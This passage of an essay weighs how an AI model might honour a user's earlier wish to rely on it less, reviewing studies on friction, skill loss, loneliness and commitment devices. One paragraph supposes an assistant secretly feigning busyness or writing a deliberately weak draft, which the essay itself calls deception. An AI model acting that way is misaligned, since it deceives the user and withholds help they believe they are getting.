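Defenders reply that the extra effort should go into the task. This fits the evidence fairly well. Holding down four keys doesn't improve an essay, but answering a question about its argument can produce a sentence for it. In Asher and colleagues' experiment, people took longer when asked questions but usually solved the problem, which may be why they were less frustrated. User Echo, the least frustrating of the six interfaces, also asked for something relevant to the task. But Think Multiplier, which asked people to write more about their topic, raised frustration the most.

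Another objection is that a determined user will get around any obstacle, as the participant who padded prompts with letters did. A defender can accept this, because the aim is to interrupt a habit, and someone who evades a question has at least noticed it. That reply is less convincing by the tenth week, when typing "just write it" may have become a habit too. The assistant can at least let users skip the question openly, so that nobody wastes time inventing a fake answer. A student who knows they will skip it every time needs a firmer limit.

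Friction also burdens people who never asked for it. Suppose an assistant added ten seconds to a kind of request that 100 million people make each day. Each day's delays would add up to more than 30 years of waiting, and many of those people would have had good reasons to ask. The burden would be uneven too. Having to type 20 words is trivial for a fast typist but painful for someone with an injured wrist.

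The best answer is to let users decide. Several of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to turn friction on and off, and one thought questioning was useful for studying but should be optional for writing. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, found some support for letting people set their own delay. Their 66 participants solved sliding puzzles with an AI helper. In one mode they pressed a button for help, and in the other they chose in advance how long they would have to be inactive before help arrived. Performance was similar, but people viewed the AI more positively with the timer. The study suggests that people can accept a delay they chose, though they may have liked not having to ask rather than the wait itself.

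Letting users choose friction makes it easier to justify but less effective. The people most likely to switch it on already want to change, and they can switch it off just when they need it. This is less of a problem for the student, because Sunday's message already amounts to switching it on, and the assistant doesn't need to slow down anyone else.

The most serious objection is that friction can become manipulation. An assistant could pretend to be busy, or write a deliberately weak draft so that the student gives up and starts again alone. The student might practice more, but the assistant would have deceived them, and they couldn't turn off a feature they didn't know about. Sunstein argues in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that warnings and reminders help people choose for themselves. That defense doesn't cover a secretly weak draft, which takes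 away an option the student thinks they have.

Disclosure solves most of this and has little downside, because a pause doesn't depend on secrecy. The frozen credit card slows its owner down even though the owner knows about the ice. An assistant can tell the student that it is asking a question because of Sunday's request, and that the student can skip it. It should also word the question carefully. "Are you sure you want to give up on becoming a writer?" makes its purpose clear, but it works by making the student ashamed.

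### Two replies to the student on Thursday

Suppose the student asks for the draft at 11 p.m. and the assistant decides to slow things down. It could impose a wait:

> "On Sunday you asked me to make you write your own first drafts. If you still want this one from me, I'll write it in ten minutes. You can cancel before then."

Or it could ask for a start:

> "On Sunday you asked me to make you write your own first drafts. What do you want to argue? If you give me two or three rough sentences, I'll help you build your opening paragraph from them. If you tell me you need the whole draft tonight, I'll write it now."

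Both replies explain the delay and leave the draft available. The ten-minute wait is harder to fake, since padding doesn't shorten it, and it might work for a student who asked on impulse. But the student will probably spend the time on their phone, as people tend to do something else during a long lockout. Writing will be just as unpleasant at 11:10 as it was at 11:00, so a student with present bias has little new reason to choose it. If the essay is due at midnight, the wait also uses up a sixth of the time left, even for someone who had a good reason to ask.

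A student with a good reason can answer the question in a few words. A student who is merely stuck only has to type two sentences instead of writing an essay, and those sentences are useful whatever happens next. A student who already has an outline would find the question redundant, so the assistant should accept the outline and ask for the first paragraph. The assistant should also keep going in small steps, because the results for User Echo suggest that two sentences followed by a complete draft would give the student little practice.

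The question is the better reply for this student. The wait might suit someone who wanted to consult AI less often and didn't care about learning to write, since a question can lead to a longer conversation. Neither suits the dyslexic user, because a wait would delay their email and a request for a rough version would make them do the part of writing they find hardest.

Even a good question takes up some of the student's evening, so it is worth asking only if the student loses something they would miss by relying on the assistant for drafts.

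## Does the wish to cut back point to a real harm?

A student who regrets asking for drafts may have noticed their writing getting worse, or may only feel that a good student wouldn't ask. If they have noticed a real decline, the instruction they gave on Sunday is evidence that the drafts harm them, so the assistant has a reason to take it seriously on Thursday. If the drafts do no harm, the instruction may express only guilt, as the dyslexic user's did.

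The four views don't depend equally on the answer. People who would follow the reflective wish, or slow the student down, have a much better case if the student loses something by relying on AI. Those who favor the present request can admit some harm and still think an adult may risk it. The case for enforcement depends least on harm, because people may bind themselves for any reason. Someone might want to write their own wedding speech even if an assistant would write a better one and they will never need that skill again. A wish can deserve respect without pointing to harm, but the assistant then has only the person's earlier statement to weigh against their later request.

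### Who wants to use AI less

Teenagers have written vivid accounts of trying to stop using chatbots. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, analyzed 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters. The writers presented themselves as 13 to 17 years old. In 19% of the posts they were frustrated that they couldn't stop or cut down, and in 11% they asked how to quit. Some had deleted the app many times and reinstalled it when they felt low. They described losing sleep, skipping classes and no longer answering friends.

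These posts show that some teenagers want to stop and find it very hard, but they don't show how many do. The researchers searched for words such as "unhealthy," "quit" and variants of "addict," so they were unlikely to find posts by teenagers who chat happily for half an hour after school. It is also hard to tell what caused what. Many of the teenagers had started using the service because they were lonely or distressed, and some lost interest once they made friends or began a relationship. For them, heavy use may have been partly a symptom of loneliness, even if it later made the loneliness worse.

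Some teenagers hid their use because they expected others to judge them, and one asked, "if it brings me joy, is it actually a bad thing?" Fear of judgment is poor evidence of harm, as the dyslexic user's case showed. Skipping classes is much better evidence, whether or not the person feels ashamed.

Young adults who use general-purpose chatbots describe something milder. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, 74 of the 290 respondents (about a quarter) agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. The researchers recruited only people who used chatbots at least weekly, through a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns, so we can't generalize the figure to all young adults.

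Feeling dependent is also different from wanting to cut back. The dependent group was more eager than the rest to use chatbots in daily life and at work, and typically agreed strongly that chatbots made life easier. Some said their grades had improved, though one of them admitted that handing over schoolwork had also reduced how much they learned. People can notice a drawback like this and think the benefits outweigh it, so the number who would give an instruction like Sunday's may be well below 74.

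### Problematic use and the word "addiction"

Researchers usually call use problematic when a person struggles to control it and it interferes with other parts of life. Namvarpour and colleagues looked for six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioral addictions. The activity dominates the person's thoughts (salience) and changes how they feel (mood modification). They need more of it to get the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It causes conflict with other people or within themselves, and they return to it after quitting (relapse).

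Questionnaires measure such signs by asking people to rate statements. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two of these measures in a four-week trial with 981 adults. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial together. The emotional dependence scale covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The problematic use scale covered excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. Most people scored close to the minimum of 1 on both. After a week of daily use, the averages were 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use.

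Researchers disagree about whether high scores amount to an addiction. In 2025, the title of an article in a psychiatry journal asked whether "generative artificial intelligence addiction syndrome" was a new disorder. The same year, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux said in their own title that people are not becoming "AIholic." Milton and colleagues, who cite both articles, share the worry that judging AI use by the symptoms of drug addiction can make ordinary use look like an illness. Namvarpour and colleagues avoid the word "addict," although the teenagers often used it, and note that heavy use is harmful only if it causes distress or impairment.

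The skeptics have a good point that the signs don't show harm by themselves. A keen runner may think about running all day, need longer runs to feel satisfied, become irritable when injured and start again against a doctor's advice. Most of us would call this a passion unless the runner was losing a job or ruining a knee over it. The teenagers who skipped meals and classes were suffering that kind of harm, but a programmer who feels uneasy when their coding assistant is down probably isn't.

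The scales can also miss people who feel dependent. In Milton and colleagues' survey, those who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales. Their typical answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, and their typical answer about being emotionally dependent was the lowest available. Only five of them used chatbots for companionship. They complained of turning to AI constantly, letting it think for them and losing abilities, which a questionnaire about craving and distress will not detect. Some may also have felt dependent without thinking they relied on AI *too much*, which would fit their enthusiasm for it.

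It matters little whether the word "addiction" applies to the student. They could probably resist asking for a draft, and they would have reason to worry about the drafts even if resisting were easy. But for a 15-year-old who has reinstalled an app ten times, the loss of control is a large part of the harm.

### What reliance does to skill

The best evidence of harm concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made functions. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because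 it ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
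| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have asked better questions. Still, those who asked for explanations scored about as well as people without AI. The bottom row is relevant to the student, who might learn from a finished draft by questioning the assistant about it. But two programmers are too few to show that this works, and a student who asks for a draft at 11 p.m. is unlikely to stay up to study it.

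In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether help also makes people give up sooner. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

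Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who had copied answers from the assistant. In a second experiment, which analyzed 585 people, they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

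Results in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. About 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems, although they had started out about as able as everyone else. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. The few who had ignored the assistant did best, at 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation could explain some of this. Liu and colleagues also paid people the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so no one had a strong reason to persist. A student with a grade at stake might try harder.

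Other experiments had similar results, with exceptions. The high school trial in which hints avoided a loss of learning involved about 1,000 math students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice and 17% worse in an exam without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and Fu varied how much it cost people to request help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once they no longer had it. People who put more effort into solving puzzles alone tended to improve more.

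In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had received AI help with a game later played about as well without it as people who had never had any. The helped group did better by a quarter of a disc per game, which is well within the range of chance. But those who scored best with the assistant tended to score worse without it.

Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use in practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this was not true of users linked to the teams of two elite competitions. The researchers think the elite users added AI to their practice, while others let it replace practice. That fits the experiments, though programmers who reach elite teams differ from the rest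 in many other ways.

Together, the results suggest that answers on demand can leave people less able to do the task alone, and that hints and explanations do much less damage. This supports the student's worry about drafts, but not a wish to avoid AI altogether. A student who also banned AI comments on their paragraphs could lose a useful way to learn.

### Can people tell when they are losing a skill?

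If people can judge their own learning, their wishes are better evidence of harm. Shen and Tamkin's programmers seem to have judged theirs with some accuracy, since those without AI thought they had learned more, and they had. In the disc game, however, people who had received help rated their own performance in the later unaided rounds higher than the others rated theirs, although their results were not significantly better. Wu and colleagues found that scores with AI help overestimated how well people would do without it, so judging by results could also mislead people.

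These errors tend toward overconfidence. If they are common, many people who are losing a skill will never say they want to cut back, and an assistant shouldn't take their silence as evidence that their skills are intact. A user who does complain may have noticed a real decline despite getting good results. Still, Milton and colleagues measured feelings of lost ability rather than ability itself, and the programmer who felt their coding slipping might have done well on a test.

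Losing a skill may not be a harm at all. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of real conversations with Claude, compares celestial navigation with GPS. A sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill, but may be no less able to understand the world and act on their own values. By the same reasoning, tests without AI measure people in a situation they may rarely face.

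That objection is strong for skills that people want only for their results. It is weaker for programmers who have to check what an AI wrote, since Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind in finding errors. The researchers expect an even larger loss with coding agents, because working out what to ask a chat assistant may itself help people understand the task. The objection is also weak for the student, who will sit an exam without an assistant and has said they want to write better, so the lost practice is a harm by their own standards.

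### Loneliness and time with other people

People who rely on AI may also lose something they never thought to complain about. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity, so the study mainly tested everyday use rather than companionship.

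Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small change, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th if loneliness scores followed a bell curve. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person and felt more supported. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of using AI, but 42% of those who described their social lives noticed little or no change.

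Giving up AI did not significantly change people's emotional state, their broader well-being or the time they spent working. The finding about work time is only partly reassuring, because people can get different amounts done in the same number of hours. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that about half of the participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

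This is the best evidence that everyday use can affect people's social lives, because random assignment rules out the possibility that lonelier people simply chose to use AI more. It still has weaknesses. People knew how long they had gone without AI and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, which stood to earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results.

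The researchers paid people $40 a week to abstain and did not choose them for wanting to cut back. Someone who wants to use AI less might benefit more than these participants, perhaps because they have already noticed what it displaces. Or they might benefit less, if they feel guilty about a habit that does them little harm. We can't tell which from this experiment.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, everyone used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and the researchers randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for where each person had started. But the participants chose how long to talk, and an event during the trial, such as a breakup, could have made someone both lonelier and more talkative.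 The trial also can't show whether the chatbot made people lonelier overall, because nobody in it went without AI.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, heavy daily users benefited no more from giving up AI than light users did, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. One explanation is that people gradually start asking AI small questions they would otherwise have asked other people, even if each exchange takes little time. This is another reason to separate reliance from engagement.

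Impersonal conversations matter too. Fang and colleagues found that among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which reports on the trial and an analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, found that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of users. Averages across all users could easily hide harm to that group.

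The loneliness findings suggest a change to the student's plan. Under Sunday's instruction, the student goes back to facing a blank page alone. Asking a roommate's opinion of an opening argument would give the student both practice and company.

### Conversations that people like and may regret

Reliance on AI for personal decisions is harder to study, because a researcher can't mark a decision to leave a partner the way they would mark a quiz. In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give someone false beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values.

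Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest and appeared to send the messages unchanged. A few later regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me."

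The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. If people are often pleased with help that may later lead them away from their own values, their satisfaction at the time is weak evidence that the help is harmless. This is a reason not to rely only on the present request, at least for personal decisions.

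But a risk of disempowerment is not the same as harm. The researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or what happened afterward, and they acknowledge that high ratings might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ratings than average. Regret was often the sign that put a conversation in this category, so low ratings are what we would expect and don't prove that people notice the harm. Users who had come to believe something false gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

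The study also describes people much like the student but in worse trouble. Some users with severe signs of dependency said they meant to act independently, then kept returning compulsively. They asked about medical care, parenting and even whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependency, the person seemed to have no working support from other people. AI may have displaced that support, or it may have been the only support they had left. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they looked at each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time. An assistant that assumed it was the cause and withdrew could leave some of these people with no support.

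### Kinds of reliance that remain untested

None of these experiments selected people because they wanted to rely on AI less. To test the question directly, researchers would recruit students who had written something like Sunday's message, give a random half of them an assistant that withheld first drafts for a term, and then have everyone write an essay alone. They would also ask both groups whether they were glad of the arrangement, both during a hard week and afterward. Until someone does this, we have to infer how drafts affect such students from studies of people learning fractions, puzzles and code.

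The inference is reasonable for a habit of taking finished work from AI, because the same pattern appears in several kinds of task, but it is weak for a single draft. Liu and colleagues found effects after 10 to 15 minutes of use, but they tested people immediately and didn't check whether the effects lasted. It is also unclear how losses would add up over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, while companies' records cover huge numbers of users but don't measure what anyone has learned.

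Much less is known about people who want to make more of their own decisions. The Claude conversations show that some users hand over choices and regret it, but no experiment here tested whether people decide worse, or trust themselves less, after months of asking an assistant what to do. The same is true of emotional support. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, so their results don't show what happens when people give up a chatbot they depend on for comfort. Teenagers on the Character.AI forum described something like grief when the company removed their favorite characters, which is a reason to be careful about sudden limits.

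The evidence doesn't cover the dyslexic user either, because experiments on learning measure only what people lose when AI does a task they are trying to learn.

An assistant can therefore give the student's wish more weight than a vague feeling of using AI too much. The student has named a skill they want and a kind of help that probably gets in the way of learning it. But a rule against that help may not make them practice, because a student who can't get a draft may still not write one.

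## Do commitment devices and self-set limits work?

The student might never settle on a clear rule against AI drafts, or might set one and then open a different assistant. They might also keep the rule all term and end up with lower grades and no better prose. To judge a limit, we need to know whether people adopt it, whether it changes what they do, and whether they end up better off, because it can do well on one measure and badly on another.

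### Locked savings and smoking deposits

Two well-known trials took place at the same rural bank in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested an account that clients couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients got no financial reward for accepting the restriction.

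The researchers chose at random which clients to approach. Of the 710 who received an offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. A year later, the chosen clients' savings, including those of clients who turned the offer down, had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group. That difference was about 80% of what the clients had started with.

Results varied widely around the average. Half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, about $2. The account blocked withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. Clients could have arranged automatic transfers, but only two did, partly because many rarely used the accounts the money would have come from. Similarly, a rule against AI drafts doesn't ensure that the student writes.

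Some of the gain may have come from the sales visit, in which marketers talked to clients about saving and helped them set goals. Another group had the same talk but wasn't offered an account. Clients who were offered the account did not save significantly more on average than this group, but they were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all.

Clients who reached their goal seemed content with the arrangement. Of the 110 accounts that passed their chosen date within the year, clients left the savings in 109. Many accounts were nearly empty, though, so some of these decisions probably involved very little money.

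The account also let clients withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought documents to prove it. Nobody had done so after six months. This suggests that allowing exceptions need not undo a commitment, although an assistant could hardly ask the student for similar proof.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher contract. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned their money. If they failed, it gave the money to charity. Only 83 of the 781 smokers offered the contract (11%) signed. By the end, signers had deposited an average of about $11, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

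The bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test after a year, when no money depended on the result. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. In the control group, 9% to 15% passed, so the offer raised quitting by about a third. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit. They had usually stopped adding money early, which limited what they lost.

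The contract itself may explain only part of the trial's effect. In the largest round, 11.5% of the 515 smokers who received the offer passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Only nine of the 515, or less than 2%, had both signed and passed, so even if none of the nine would have quit without the contract, they can't account for the whole 3-point gap. The rest could be chance, or the offer may have prompted some people to quit without signing, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. The paper also discloses that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

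### Does wanting a limit show that someone needs one?

Most people turned both of these offers down. Some had no trouble with self-control, and others may have had trouble they didn't expect. Ashraf and colleagues found some evidence that people with self-control problems were more likely to sign up. They had asked clients to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one in a month, and to make a similar choice between six and seven months ahead. Women who were impatient only when the smaller sum was available today were 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account. Among men the link was weak and not statistically significant.

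A trial with gym members gives more reason for doubt. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts under which people would forfeit a payment unless they went to the gym often enough. Many accepted and exercised more as a result. But about half of those who took such a contract also took one that penalized them for going too often.

It is hard to see why a self-control problem would make someone want both contracts. Some participants may have wanted to please the researchers or misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, even though it changed their behavior as intended.

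An assistant that suggests a limit and gets a "sure" in reply has therefore learned very little. Sunday's message is better evidence because the student thought of the rule and worded it without prompting.

People who have good reasons to want a limit can also choose a bad limit. In *When Commitment Fails*, the economist Anett John offered Filipino bank clients an account with fixed regular installments and let them choose their own penalty for falling behind. Average savings rose about three times as much as with an account that only restricted withdrawals. But many clients chose penalties too low to make them save, missed installments and paid the penalties, according to a 2014 summary of the same title by Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit whose staff supported the research.

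John argues that people who only partly foresee their own weakness sign weak contracts and then break them, while those who foresee it fully are more cautious about signing but choose penalties that work. The model of present bias likewise predicts that a student who expects a small hurdle to be enough will set a weak limit and then break it. Although the average result was good, some clients saved nothing and also paid a penalty.

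### Limits on phones

Phone limits are closer to the student's case, because people set them on something they want to keep using. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on their other apps. Anyone who reached an app's limit lost access to it. Most could get extra time, usually after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, but some could not. Any change to a limit took effect the next day.

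Nobody paid these participants to set limits, but 78% set binding ones and kept using them into the final weeks. The group spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the control group on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The effect shrank only slightly over 12 weeks.

The limits also seemed to leave people better off by their own standards. People reported losing less sleep to their phones and using them less mindlessly, and their screen time was closer to what they considered ideal. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. Allcott and colleagues report a gain in general well-being only for a separate group, whom they paid to cut back. That gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, and changes in happiness and life satisfaction were not significant.

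The paid group could earn $50 for each hour they took off their average daily use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and was still down 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three after that. This suggests that using something less for a while can weaken the habit, which is encouraging for someone who wants to feel less tempted. If drafting works the same way, the student may need the rule for only one term.

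Carrera and colleagues' finding about noise seems to apply less to these limits. Allcott and colleagues point out that their participants kept the limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members had accepted an unfamiliar contract once. People who used the limits more also showed more signs of self-control problems on other measures.

The setting was favorable, however. In the surveys, participants reported how much they would ideally use each app and were guided through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Participants had also volunteered through online ads in the first months of the pandemic. The app recorded only phone use, so someone who switched to a laptop would have appeared to cut back.

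Other apps put a short pause before a tempting app opens. *Directing Smartphone Use Through the Self-Nudge App One Sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users of one such app for six weeks. After the pause, people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open the app they had chosen to restrict. By the sixth week, they also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first.

These are large effects for such a small obstacle, but the second figure compares users with their own first week, when their motivation was probably highest. Riedel also developed the app. And it is easier to decide against looking at Instagram than against asking an AI for a draft, because skipping Instagram has no bad consequences, while a student who goes without the draft still has an essay due.

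### Rules that users weaken

Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, found much less encouraging results with HabitLab, a browser extension for spending less time on websites users select. When people installed it, they chose how strongly it should intervene, and few chose no intervention. HabitLab then asked them again on later visits to those sites. Among the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times, 73% were choosing no intervention by the 200th answer.

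These users don't seem to have thought of themselves as giving up. In a further study, HabitLab let 644 people decide when it should next ask whether they wanted an intervention. They could have put the question off for a week, but the most common choice was to have no intervention now and be asked again on the next visit. Kovacs and colleagues compare this to a dieter who keeps lapsing, each time promising that it is only this once.

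Other explanations are possible. Some people may have installed HabitLab to get through a deadline that had since passed, or found that the interventions no longer helped. Others may have liked the question as a reminder, though it was not an effective one, since people stayed on a site about equally long whether or not the question appeared first. They typically answered it in about a second and a half.

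This suggests an assistant may not help for long if it only asks whether Sunday's rule still applies, because the student might soon dismiss the question as automatically as a cookie banner.

Timing probably helps explain why the phone limits lasted when HabitLab's users gave theirs up. HabitLab asked people how strict to be just after they had opened a tempting site, and applied the answer immediately. On the phones, a more lenient limit didn't start until the next day, so raising it didn't help someone who wanted to keep scrolling now. The two studies also differed in many other ways, and Allcott and colleagues paid participants to complete their surveys.

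If the student can cancel Sunday's rule at 11 p.m. on Thursday and get the draft a moment later, they are like HabitLab's users. If canceling requires a day's notice, they are closer to the people with phone limits. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied how long people had to wait for extra time, which could help show how much delay is needed, but they left those results for a separate paper.

### Strict limits and soft ones

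HabitLab also has unusually good data on how much strictness matters. In one study, it picked an intervention at random each time someone visited Facebook.

| Strength | Example | Typical visit (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Facebook opens as usual. | 199 | – |
| Easy | A timer at the top of the page shows the time spent. | 185 | 7% |
| Medium | The user has to set a time limit for the visit. | 161 | 19% |
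| Hard | A countdown closes the page when it runs out. | 135 | 32% |

A hard intervention saved more than four times as much time per visit as an easy one. Someone could switch the hard one off on three visits out of four and still save slightly more time than someone who always kept the easy one on. By that arithmetic, strict limits are worth having even if people often suspend them, as long as they don't abandon them.

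In their review of earlier tools, Lukoff and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strictly to enforce limits. Strong enforcement reduces screen time more, but it frustrates people until they get rid of the tool. People tolerate weak enforcement, such as a warning they can dismiss, but they routinely dismiss it. Researchers have tried intermediate designs. One makes people type a string of digits before a distracting app will open, and another locks the phone for longer each time its owner goes over a limit.

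Being able to adjust a limit may help people keep it. Kovacs and colleagues randomly varied how often HabitLab asked 1,108 users about difficulty. Users asked on a quarter of visits had a 22% lower dropout rate than those asked on every visit. Never asking brought no significant improvement over asking every time. For the student, reviewing the rule monthly might work better than being asked about it before every essay or never discussing it.

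In a 2023 study, Lukoff and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by letting people choose how strict their limits were. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change how they used YouTube watched it through an app called SwitchTube. In one week the app opened on a page of recommendations, and in another it hid them and opened on a search box. In the last week, people could switch between the two.

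Participants felt most in control when they could switch between the search and recommendation versions. Their typical rating was 5.4 out of 7 for the switchable version, 5 for search and 4.1 for recommendations, but the difference between 5.4 and 5 was not statistically significant. Participants also always used the switchable version last, so they may have rated it higher because they had grown used to the app.

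The search version was more restrictive but didn't reduce viewing. People typically spent 145 minutes a week in it, compared with 117 in the version with recommendations and 107 when they could switch between the two. They started fewer videos in the search version but spent longer on each. This may have been a success for many of them, because in a survey before the trial, about half of the goals YouTube users gave were about what they watched, and 37% were about watching less. The student similarly wants a different kind of help, and might spend longer with an assistant that comments on paragraphs than with one that writes the whole essay.

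An assistant could offer a similar pair of modes, one that only coaches and one that also writes. Some SwitchTube users made good use of the choice by starting with a search and turning on recommendations once they had found what they came for. But the typical participant switched modes eight or nine times in a week. If the student can leave the coaching mode that easily, it will help when they have forgotten their plan but do little when they want to abandon it.

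### Gambling self-exclusion

Gamblers can set much stricter limits on themselves. In a self-exclusion scheme, they ask a casino or a public body to bar them from gambling, often for years, and they usually can't cancel the exclusion before the period ends. GAMSTOP, the national scheme for online gambling in Great Britain, bars people for at least six months from every gambling site licensed there. Someone who wants to return after that has to ask, then wait 24 hours.

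Missouri introduced a lifetime ban of this kind for its casinos in 1996. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues, 2010) followed up 113 people four to ten years after they had joined. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems with it. But half of those who had tried to get into a Missouri casino had succeeded at least once, and the ban did not keep people out of casinos in other states. Online gamblers can similarly get around a national scheme by using unlicensed foreign sites or someone else's account.

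Nelson and colleagues concluded that joining the scheme had helped people more than its enforcement had. That is hard to establish without a comparison group, since people tend to join when their gambling is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. If it is true, it suggests that setting a limit can provide much of the benefit even when people can sometimes get around it.

The student's Sunday message may not bring the same benefit. Signing a lifetime ban means admitting to a serious problem and accepting a permanent consequence, whereas the student typed one sentence. Writing out the reasons for the rule, or telling a friend about it, would make the decision more like signing a ban. The student's rule is also even easier to get around, because the student can switch assistants without getting past casino staff or traveling to another state.

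### What may carry over to assistants used for work

Limits are harder to set on a tool that people need for their work. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, interviewed 11 people who used computers for at least four hours a day. Seven of the eight who had tried tools such as blockers and time trackers were dissatisfied, mainly because the tools couldn't distinguish between different uses of the same website. One participant had to turn off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time than before. Similarly, a student who blocks ChatGPT to avoid using it for drafts will sooner or later unblock it for help with a difficult article, and will then be able to use it for drafts again.

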